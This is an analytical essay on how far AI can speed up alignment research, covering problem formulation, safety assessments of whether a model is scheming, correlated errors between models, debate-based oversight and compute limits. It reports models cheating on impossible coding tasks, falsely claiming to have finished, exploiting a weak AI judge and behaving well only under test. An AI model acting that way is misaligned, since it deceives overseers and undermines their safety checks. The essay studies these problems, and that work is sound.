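This kind of deference can make a slow task look fast. If a researcher accepts an agent's definition of honesty after ten minutes of discussion, a time sheet will list ten minutes for formulating the problem. The speedup is real if the agent's definition is as good as the one the researcher would have reached in a week. The trial can't be used to judge whether that is likely, because both options were designed to be reasonable. People may also defer less on a project they have worked on for years than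 on a fictional cooperative they learned about an hour ago.

A reasonable choice can do harm if everyone makes it. The coin flips gave different participants different agents, but alignment teams that use the same model will probably get similar advice. If that model recommends a definition of deception that leaves out misleading true statements, most of the teams may adopt it. Their studies would then agree with one another but all miss this kind of deception.

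Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies test how well people make the decisions reserved for them by mixing flawed proposals with the agents' real ones and counting how many the approvers reject. A laboratory could test its research planning in the same way, for example by proposing a benchmark that a model could pass by refusing every question.

### Africa's argument that formulation is the bottleneck

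*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, March 2026) argues that formalisation and strategic judgement hold alignment research back more than technical execution does. *Formalisation* here means turning a vague concern into a precise question that researchers can work on, with or without mathematics. One of the paper's examples is the "persona" of a language model, the character it seems to adopt in conversation. Researchers could treat it as a cluster in the model's internal activity, a hidden variable that influences many outputs, or a state that the model tends to return to. Each choice leads to different experiments. An agent can readily list twenty more formalisations, but Africa doubts that it can tell which one captures what people were worried about.

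He expects AI to automate a task sooner if people can easily check the result, specify the task well and get quick feedback, if there is plenty of training data, and if the task combines few fields. He used these criteria to sort alignment research into four kinds of work and made a forecast for each.

| Kind of work | Alignment example | Africa's forecast, March 2026 | Evidence by November 2026 |
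|---|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months | OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided |
| Open-ended work within one field | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Continued progress, with no limit in sight | Opus 5.5 was more efficient than experts on TasteVal |
| Formalisation | Defining deception well enough to test for it | About a twofold gain, with no large jump within 18 months | People still wrote the definitions in the August study |
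| Strategic judgement | Deciding which threats the field should study | Probably the last to be automated | People still set the higher-level directions |

The forecast for execution now looks too optimistic, at least at the early end of its range, although not all of OpenAI's tasks were well specified. AI has done well on open-ended work. The 18 months forecast for formalisation run until September 2027, and nothing so far contradicts that forecast, but it has not been properly tested. Africa called the quantitative evidence on formalisation thin and asked readers to tell him about any good benchmark. TasteVal, published seven months later, covers only choosing experiments and interpreting results.

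His main evidence was that teams working on three of the five research agendas he considered said they had not yet found the right precise questions. This evidence is self-reported and covers only a few agendas, and a team that lacks a good question might also lack people or computing power. Still, the August study is consistent with his claim, since the study contains no case of an agent defining a failure for itself.

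Africa's bottleneck should matter least on well-specified tasks, because somebody has already formulated the problem. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, a study of AI research in general, is therefore weaker evidence against Africa than it may seem. According to Globaia's summary, the assessment estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of that speedup to AI, mainly because it helped researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR as having observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

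Africa's claim can be true even if, as Leike remarks, decisions requiring taste take up very little of his colleagues' time. A badly formulated question can waste the time spent on later tasks. Suppose a team spends an hour agreeing on a test for deception, then three months coding experiments and interpreting the results before realising that the test measures how well models follow instructions. Formulation took only an hour, but doing it better would have saved almost all of the three months.

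If Africa's twofold gain applied to the invented project, formulation would take five days instead of eight, and the overall speedup would rise from 3.0 to 3.3. Choosing directions would still take eight days, so the overall speedup could not exceed 7.7 however fast the other tasks became. Africa concludes that funders should stop paying for people who mainly implement other people's ideas, and invest in researchers with good taste. That follows if the ideas are as scarce as he thinks, but junior researchers have traditionally learned taste by running experiments, and a field that stops hiring them may later run short of senior ones.

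Africa names several developments that could prove his forecast wrong. Tools that quickly turned a proposed definition into testable predictions would let researchers reject bad definitions early and give developers something to train models on. Reasoning ability might improve suddenly across many fields at once. He also considers that taste might be only a quick substitute for search, in which case a system that can search widely enough won't need it.

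### Solving famous problems and posing new ones

Mathematics offers a partial test of that last idea, since AI has recently solved problems that had been open for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for fluid motion. According to Pistillo and colleagues, about 10,000 coordinated agents worked on it for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). A single agent would have needed about a hundred years.

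Africa tentatively predicted that AI would take 6 to 12 months longer to automate well-defined mathematics than empirical machine learning. The Navier–Stokes result came six months later, when OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that take its researchers two to four hours. How soon AI can solve a problem seems to depend more on whether the problem is clear and a computer can check the answer than on how hard people find it.

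The result is strong evidence that the agents are good at solving problems that people have already posed. Mathematicians had long agreed that the question was important, and the prize came with an exact statement of what would count as an answer. The agents did not have to choose the problem or work out what it meant.

Solving such a problem also requires posing many smaller ones. A long proof needs intermediate claims, and often new definitions, and the solver has to judge which are worth pursuing. The agents must have been good at this, but they could judge an intermediate claim by whether it brought them closer to the theorem, and a computer could check each step. Researchers choosing a definition of honesty have no comparable target to test it against. If they choose the wrong one, they can prove or measure a great deal and learn little about whether a model will deceive them.

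Better evidence that an AI system can pose problems well would be a question or definition that it proposed without being given a target and that experts then found worth adopting. In alignment, for example, an agent might identify a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had named and design a test for it that other teams later used.

### Making a bottleneck explicit enough to automate

A proposal on an online forum for alignment research recommends studying one bottleneck in the scientific process until researchers can state exactly what makes it hard, on the view that automating it should then be fairly straightforward. Most people who plan to automate research instead start from a technology and ask which task it could do.

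Its model is the measuring instrument, which automates observations that a person used to make. A machine that imitated a person putting a finger in water and reporting in words how hot it feels would automate the old task faithfully, but it would be much less useful than a thermometer. A thermometer is useful because people noticed that a single number, temperature, predicts what will happen when all sorts of things come into contact. Most of the value came from that discovery rather than from the automation.

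The proposal's second example is AI Feynman, a program that searches data for simple structure. Given measurements from hundreds of sensors inside a piston, such a program might find that pressure, volume and temperature summarise nearly everything that matters. That would automate the part of problem formulation that involves finding the few quantities worth asking about.

By this standard, an AI judge that rates a conversation's honesty out of ten resembles the artificial finger, because it reproduces a human impression, including any confusion in it. A thermometer for honesty would measure a quantity that predicts how a model behaves in many situations the test didn't include. The August study suggests that single benchmarks don't do this, because gains on one did not carry over to others. A researcher who could explain what a successful set of benchmarks had in common might be closer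 to a useful definition.

The proposal has two weaknesses. First, making a bottleneck explicit requires skill at formulating problems, which is already in short supply. The proposal's supporters admit that people have tried to spell out the scientific method for a couple of centuries, mostly with poor results. Second, TasteVal shows that understanding need not come first. Models became better than experts at choosing experiments although nobody had explained what makes an experiment well chosen, and Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that this may have been a by-product of general training. But those models had a score to guide them. Where no score exists, as in much of the conceptual research that worries Carlsmith, somebody still has to discover what to measure.

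## Interpreting results and judging whether a model is safe

Suppose an alignment team has defined honesty and built tests for it, and a new model passes 99 percent of them. The model may be honest, it may have recognised the tests and behaved well only while taking them, or it may be honest in short conversations but deceptive in week-long tasks that no test covers. All three would give the same score, so somebody has to judge how likely each is.

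Interpreting results may be the slowest of the five component tasks. In the invented 100-day project, it takes ten of the 33 days that remain with AI, more than any other task. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes the question of whether a model is safe as "unsafe to verify", so alignment researchers also have to rely on proxies. Some give models honesty tests. Others build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, or probes, which are small programs meant to detect what a model believes from its internal activity.

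A model can do well on proxies and still have problems they don't measure. After the August study, Anthropic noted that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. The agents' methods may also have damaged abilities that nobody measured.

### From test results to an overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues base their warning about automated alignment on this kind of judgement. The overall safety assessment that ends each round of research must include an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The estimate must be calibrated, and low enough to justify using the model. If a developer gives each of a hundred models a 1 percent chance of scheming, about one of them should be scheming.

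An assessment can be a formal argument, a risk report or one person's opinion. Bowkis and colleagues even count a survey of research staff as an assessment, like the one Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders sometimes check these assessments. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report, then updated its review in anticipation of changes to the report.

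A good safety assessment depends on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. People have to decide how far a result on a proxy applies to the model itself, then combine many results that may be wrong for the same reason. A mistake in combining them can make the whole assessment wrong even if every paper's uncertainty estimates are correct, whereas misreading a proxy makes a single paper wrong.

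Training can build such errors into an agent's work. If reviewers consistently overrate tests with many questions, an agent that learns from their ratings will produce long tests, and the same reviewers will approve them.

Human researchers make systematic errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. Physics recovered because people kept testing their ideas and being wrong in the meantime did little harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on having time to correct their mistakes, because one overoptimistic assessment could put a misaligned model into use before anybody finds the error. Current models often write out their plans in their reasoning or misbehave in obvious ways, so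 the argument is stronger for future models. Developers can still learn from mistakes with weaker models, but this helps only if the lessons also apply to stronger ones.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues show how combining evidence can go wrong by imagining ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming. All ten rely on the assumption that the "persona selection model" is correct. This theory explains a language model's behaviour by the character that training has led it to play. Their example has no numbers, but adding simple ones shows how much the shared assumption matters.

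Suppose a developer initially thinks the model is as likely to be scheming as not. Each of ten papers is certain to be reassuring if the model isn't scheming, and has a 50 percent chance of being reassuring if it is. If the papers are independent, the probability that all ten are reassuring when the model is scheming is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. After ten reassuring papers, the developer should put the probability of scheming at about 0.1 percent.

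Now suppose the theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, all ten papers will be reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The probability that a scheming model gets ten reassuring results is then 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1, or just over 0.10. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is scheming, given those results, is 0.101 / (0.101 + 1), or about 9 percent. A developer who treats the papers as independent underestimates this probability by a factor of more than 90.

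| Reassuring papers | Probability of scheming if the papers are independent | Probability of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

After the first ten papers, more papers of the same kind are almost worthless. But if a study of the theory itself cut the chance that the theory is wrong from 10 to 1 percent, the probability of scheming would fall to about 1.1 percent.

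To make this correction, the developer has to know about the shared assumption. A shared technique is easy to spot, but other connections are hidden, and comparing papers in pairs won't always reveal them. Three papers can be related like these three facts: the result of one coin toss, the result of another, and whether the two match. Any two of the facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed models couldn't do this becomes unreliable at once.

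A developer could base the assessment on a few key papers, but if an agent chooses them, the assessment depends on the agent's judgement. Some safety engineers propose drawing a network of probabilities that shows which claims depend on which, but this only helps with the connections people have thought of.

One commenter on the paper thought it overemphasised miscalibration, because people usually know when a source is unreliable and give it less weight. On this view, a developer might treat millions of AI-written papers as if they were thousands of human-written ones, and the main harm would be lost productivity.

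This reply works if the papers' flaws are independent. Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that each paper has an 80 percent chance of being worthless, meaning that it would be reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. If the flaws are independent, 66 such papers lower the probability of scheming as far as ten sound ones, so agents that write papers ten times as fast would still get there sooner. But if there is an 80 percent chance that a single flaw makes every paper worthless, the probability of scheming stays above 44 percent however many papers the agents write. A developer can therefore correct for independent errors by discounting AI-written work, but also needs to know how far the errors are shared.

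### Why errors in agents' work may be harder to find

Human research also contains shared assumptions and undetected mistakes, so the case against automation depends on agents making these problems worse. Current models make many errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from spring 2026 in which models faced impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and in 29 percent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons this may change.

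Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They rewarded a model for solutions to math problems that a weaker model accepted as correct. As training went on, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

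Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers can learn to check file names, but a model may pick up clues that people don't notice.

The best-supported reason is that agents' errors are correlated, because they share training data and often the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors grow more similar as models become more capable. Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *The Oracle's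 Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Taking a majority vote among models also doesn't remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

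Even a modest correlation between models' errors matters when one model checks another. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10 percent of serious flaws. Both will miss 1 percent of the flaws if their misses are independent, but 3.25 percent if the correlation is 0.25. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.25 between errors in the outputs of 15 open-weight models. Using probes on the models' internal activity reduced false agreement between pairs of models from 13.3 to 9.1 percent of false claims. But the probes did better only because they were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those in the outputs.

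Agents can converge on the same ideas as well as the same errors. In the August study, 98 percent of the methods agents proposed for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique. Wen and colleagues found in April that agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches. Giving each agent its own direction kept their ideas more varied and raised their scores. In the August study, however, starting agents from different human ideas did not raise scores. Developers can reduce some of the similarity, but the agents still share a model.

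Finally, agents produce more research than people have time to read, so reviewers may rush. Agents may also find solutions that people can't follow. A computer can check a proof that nobody understands, as the Navier–Stokes result shows. But somebody first has to state precisely what the proof should establish, and nobody has done that for the claim that a model is safe.

### What checking does to the speedup

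Amdahl's formula accounts only for time. If people can't tell whether an agent's conclusion is right, reliability may limit progress even when time does not. A laboratory could finish its experiments in a day and still have no better grounds for calling the model safe.

People can recover some lost reliability by spending more time on checking. Ten extra days of checking would lengthen the invented project from 33 days to 43 and cut the overall speedup from 3.0 to 2.3. Interpretation and checking would then take 20 days together, the same time that interpretation alone took without AI.

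Ten days of checking may be too few. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a survey in which 46 percent of scientists who said AI saved them time reported spending more than a quarter of that time checking its output. AI saves 67 days in the invented project, so checking for a quarter of that time would take almost 17 days and reduce the overall speedup to 2.0. If checking always took a quarter of the time saved, no project could speed up more than fourfold, because even an AI that did all 100 days of work instantly would add 25 days of checking. The survey wasn't about alignment, where the stakes call for more checking than usual.

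Having AI do the checking could get around this limit, but AI did not improve accuracy in a randomised study described in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026). In the study, 103 teams assessed whether research was reproducible. Teams without AI scored 94 percent, teams with AI assistance 91 percent, and teams led by AI about 37 percent. The teams without AI also found more coding errors. Agents have improved rapidly, so the 37 percent figure probably understates what they can do now.

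*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gives a somewhat better picture of AI reviewers. Agents wrote two papers, and their own final reviews pointed out many of the same limitations as human experts. External AI reviewers rejected the drafts, but the agents did not rethink their data or methods in response, which suggests that they are better at finding faults than at fixing them. Because both papers were poor, the results don't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or simply reject everything.

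When researchers skip the checks, they leave them to whoever uses their work. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) calls this backlog "verification debt" and warns that repeated agreement between models is not independent evidence. In alignment, many of the skipped checks would fall to the people who write the overall safety assessment, who may have only weeks to do them.

Reviewers could check a sample of the results, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) proposes, and publish the error rate. If they picked 60 of 1,000 results at random and found no errors, they could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 5 percent of the results were wrong. This takes 6 percent of the effort of a full check, but up to about 50 errors could remain. The method also can't detect mistakes that the reviewers would not recognise, so ten papers that rely on the same false theory could all pass.

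### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

How much checking a result needs depends on what could show it is wrong, which differs across Carlsmith's three kinds of research: number-go-up work, normal science and conceptual research. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science because they can compare theories with observations and check the mathematics. If they doubt an interpretation, they can test it with another experiment.

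Conceptual research, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, has no tests that would settle disagreements, so they tend to last. In alignment, this kind of research includes identifying new threats and planning overall strategy.

Alignment researchers doing normal science have one advantage over biologists in that they can read and change every part of the system they study. But Carlsmith considers an overall safety assessment at least partly conceptual, since it combines different kinds of evidence into a conclusion that nobody wants to test by risking failure. The judgement that most worries Bowkis and colleagues is therefore partly conceptual work, which people are worst at evaluating.

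He proposes automating in stages. Developers would first automate empirical alignment research, which people can evaluate fairly well, and then use it to improve the evaluation of conceptual work. Agents could plant errors in philosophical arguments and measure which review methods catch them. They could also build toy civilisations, have other agents forecast what will happen in them, and run the simulations to check the forecasts. If this worked, the fast tasks would speed up the slowest one, which would raise the limit on the overall speedup in Amdahl's formula.

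Testing review methods on planted errors might not work if those errors are unlike natural ones. A method could catch 95 percent of the mistakes that agents insert on purpose and still miss most of those that arise because everyone misunderstands what they are measuring.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay made the related objection that normal science already depends on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after nerve cells release them, and found figures of about one millisecond and ten milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would confirm both. One measurement had probably assumed, wrongly, that a neurotransmitter has been reabsorbed once it has left the gap between the cells. Someone who trusted only experiments might never think of this and might instead conclude that biology is messy. Alignment researchers could make the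 same mistake when two honesty tests disagree.

Carlsmith replied that his categories depend on how people can evaluate a piece of research, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in his sense because people could test its predictions. Similarly, once somebody suggests that the two measurements captured different things, an experiment can probably show whether they did.

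The commenter then pointed to a harder case, where an agent reports that a paper isn't missing any ideas. If the agent had named a missing idea, a person could usually check whether the criticism was right, but here there is nothing specific to check. Carlsmith saw no reason why this problem should be harder in alignment than in other sciences, as long as agents aren't deliberately withholding ideas. He also expected commercial pressure to make AI better at conceptual thinking in general. His answer is reasonable for most research, because a missed idea can turn up later. It is less reassuring for a safety assessment, which has to cover every important way the model could fail before people start using it.

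### Training on easier tasks

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to make agents reliable at judgements that people can't rate well. One is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on generalisation, where the skill carries over to harder ones. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict the outcomes of bad tests. Developers also can't measure how well the skill has carried over unless they can evaluate the harder task.

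Carlsmith suggests studying generalisation on problems of increasing difficulty. Researchers would train a model on easy physics problems, see how it does on somewhat harder ones, and use the pattern to predict its performance on problems they can't check. Another commenter noted that a model might learn to produce answers that look right to people. Such a model would pass at every level people can check and could still fail on harder problems.

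Experiments in which weak models train stronger ones are somewhat encouraging. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small network to predict which of a weak model's answers are correct, based on the model's internal activity, and trains a stronger model only on the answers predicted to be correct. The stronger model then teaches the next one, and the gains build up over several rounds. This resembles the plan for each generation of agents to help align its successor. But the network needs examples of right and wrong answers, and people can confidently label few answers to hard, fuzzy tasks.

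Other results show that generalisation is uneven. Wen and colleagues tried two methods that their agents had found on chat data on new tasks. Both methods worked on mathematics, but one failed on code, where the strong model's own first guesses were poorer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that models generalised from scarce or unreliable rewards only if they had first trained on examples with explicit reasoning. In both studies, the researchers could see where generalisation failed because they had correct answers to check against, which a safety assessment lacks.

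### Debate and other forms of scalable oversight

The alternative is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people or weaker AI systems judge work they couldn't judge alone. Many of these methods break a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, who may only have to settle the one point that decides the dispute.

Kenton and colleagues found that debate can keep a weak judge accurate for much longer. In a second version of their mathematics experiment, the model also played a critic that attacked each solution and received more reward when the judge rejected it. The model's peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Debate needed a limit of 150 words on each critique. Without one, the critic learned to win almost every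 time by writing long critiques, because the judge mistook length for quality.

Critics don't help every judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers, which is the more dangerous mistake in safety work. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked much less for itself after reading a critique. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so where this method works it may need little extra compute.

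People may gain more from debate than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development. They were right 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. A single AI adviser arguing for one statement did not help. Most AI judges showed no comparable gain from debate, and some became less accurate. Even after a debate, people were only a little more accurate than chance, although weighted voting among several people raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

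*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that the style of an argument shifted human judges' verdicts whichever side was right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judge by 6.3 percent on average but made two stronger judges slightly worse.

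All of these experiments used questions with known answers, and none tested an overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some of the smaller questions in an assessment will still be fuzzy. For example, a judge might have to decide how far the results of an experiment on a model organism apply to the next model. Breaking up the assessment is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

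Combining the answers is harder. Debate treats a claim as something deduced from smaller claims, so settling the smaller questions settles the main one. But the answers in a safety assessment are probabilities, and several may be wrong for the same reason. In the ten-paper example, a series of debates could show that each paper is sound if the theory is true, and the developer could still arrive at 0.1 percent instead of 9 percent. A good debater might point out the shared assumption, but the judge would then have to decide how likely it is to be false.

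Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether agents can forecast sets of correlated events, since the outcomes would later show how well the agents had combined the evidence. They also propose that agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which developers would score by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People could then examine a few studies closely instead of skimming thousands. But if all the original papers shared a false assumption, even studies that reproduced their conclusions perfectly would contain the same error.

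## Compute, waiting for people and institutional capacity

An agent that did all five component tasks as well as the best researcher would still have to wait for training runs to finish, for people to answer its questions and for a company to act on its findings. These waits could limit the overall speedup even after the intellectual work becomes fast.

### Machine time

Training a model consists of many small updates, each of which starts from the weights the last one produced. Extra processors can make each update faster up to a point, but the updates still have to run in order. Some alignment experiments are also long by design. For example, testing whether a repair survives extensive further training, which Chen and colleagues did not do, requires running that training.

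An experiment also can't start until the ones it builds on have finished. In the August study, five agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and each method took about 30 minutes to train. If the agents shared the work equally, each needed 15 hours of training per failure. Even an agent that designed and coded each method instantly would need those 15 hours, because it used each score to choose what to try next. With 150 processors, all the methods could train in half an hour, but none could build on another's results.

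In the invented 100-day project, AI sped up all 50 days of coding and experiments tenfold. If 20 of those days are machine time that agents cannot shorten, the other 30 shrink to three. The project then takes 51 days instead of 33, and the overall speedup falls from 3.0 to 2.0. Even if everything else took no time, those 20 days would limit the speedup to 5.

The researchers can do other work during the 20 days. Their own labour falls from 80 days to 31, a speedup of 2.6, so a team with several projects and enough processors speeds up its overall work by more than it speeds up any single project. A team that has to decide whether one model is safe before its release date may have no other useful work to do during the wait.

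### How far labour can replace compute

Researchers can save compute by designing experiments more carefully or trying ideas on small models first. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well this works, using the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. The more strongly companies responded by buying extra compute per employee, the higher the estimated elasticity.

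Estimates of how easily labour can replace compute depend on how compute is measured. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 when they used the raw amount of compute, which means that labour replaces it easily. In their other model, they counted how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Those experiments became more expensive relative to pay as the largest models grew, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which gave an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

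Ryan Greenblatt's model of AI research falls between these two results. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes it, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which implies an elasticity of 1. With those weights, a laboratory that gets ten times as much research labour and no extra compute would speed up as follows:

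| Elasticity between labour and compute | Speedup from ten times the labour |
|---|---|
| 0 (close to the estimate for near-frontier experiments) | 1.0 |
| 1 (Greenblatt's model) | 3.5 |
| 2.58 (the estimate for raw compute) | 5.1 |

The data can't settle which row is right. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of their training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their estimate for those experiments could be badly wrong. The higher estimate relies on raw compute, but if that were the right measure, allowing for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result. More than a year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence as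 mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

Alignment researchers face the same uncertainty about whether small experiments are enough. The repairs in the August study kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger, which suggests that they can be. But the April method, which worked in small experiments, made no clear difference on Anthropic's production system. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to extrapolate from small runs as fixed. If AI became better than people at extrapolating, the same processors would support more useful experiments.

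TasteVal offers more direct evidence that good judgement can replace compute. Its best model used processor time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. The same saving would cut the invented project's 20 machine-days to about nine and raise its overall speedup from 2.0 to 2.5. But TasteVal's experiments ran on a single processor, so they provide little evidence on questions that require experiments on very large models.

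### Who gets the compute

METR's autumn assessment attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli objects that when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling labour alone makes software progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and experimental compute makes it twice as fast. Allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

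Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Experimental compute could still be a bottleneck, because it is not the same as training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats training compute, experimental compute and the compute needed to run the agents as separate possible bottlenecks. Lorica also reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

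An alignment team gets only the compute its company allots to it, and some alignment work needs a lot. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* quotes Anthropic researchers who were trying to identify the concepts Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, represented internally. They thought finding all of them would take much more compute than training the model had. The post also discusses whether companies with human-level AI would use it for alignment or mostly to advance capabilities. Outsiders know little about how companies currently divide their compute. METR had planned to verify how much Anthropic allocates to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues note that the assessment stopped covering this partway through.

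### Agents waiting for people

Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input (reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). By Amdahl's law, an agent that worked instantly would make such a session only 1.25 times as fast, whereas instant human replies would make it five times as fast.

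The study combined usage logs with employment records, calendars, staff surveys and 17 interviews, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. The 80 percent figure describes sessions across the company, so it doesn't show how long alignment projects wait. Not all of the waiting is wasted. The user may be reading the agent's results and deciding what to do next, which is part of the research, or answering another agent. A researcher who moves between five sessions can be busy all day while each agent is idle 80 percent of the time.

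Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, since an agent in the August alignment study cost about $4 an hour to run and a human researcher cost $150. At those prices, a company should accept many idle agents to avoid one idle researcher.

The amount of text that agents produce is stronger evidence that human attention is scarce. Hochstein cites the study's estimate that a person reading 250 words a minute would need 424 hours to read a week of agent output in engineering and research. Someone reading for a full 40-hour week would get through less than a tenth of it. Much of that text probably doesn't need reading, but somebody has to decide which parts to read.

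Some of the delay comes from poor coordination. One engineer complained that agents raise trivial requests and emergencies with the same urgency. Employees have responded by building agents that sort other agents' requests, and the share of interactive sessions devoted to such "meta-work" has risen from 10 to 22 percent. Better sorting can reduce waiting without taking decisions away from people. Meetings have also increased by 16 percent among technical staff who don't manage anyone, which Quiroz-Gutierrez interprets as a sign that people spend more time on coordination and decisions.

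### Institutional capacity

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that organisations limit automated alignment research more than AI capability does. It criticises what it calls the "big" claim, that alignment research is limited by AI capability and will therefore speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded from this claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper replies that structural barriers are the main bottleneck and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity.

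Better AI would not automatically remove some institutional limits. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and may not speed up along with AI research. Outside assessments take time too. METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment of Anthropic, so it could complete two such assessments back to back in six months, or four in a year. If agents made research ten times faster, a critical period of six months to a year would contain five to ten years of research at the old pace, but no more outside assessments than before.

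Staffing is another limit. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that junior employees fell from 27 to 9 percent of Anthropic's technical hires. If fewer people become senior as a result, fewer will have the experience to review agents' work well.

The August alignment study is evidence against an institutional bottleneck, because a small team could set it up without waiting for a new institution. Chen and colleagues caution, though, that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

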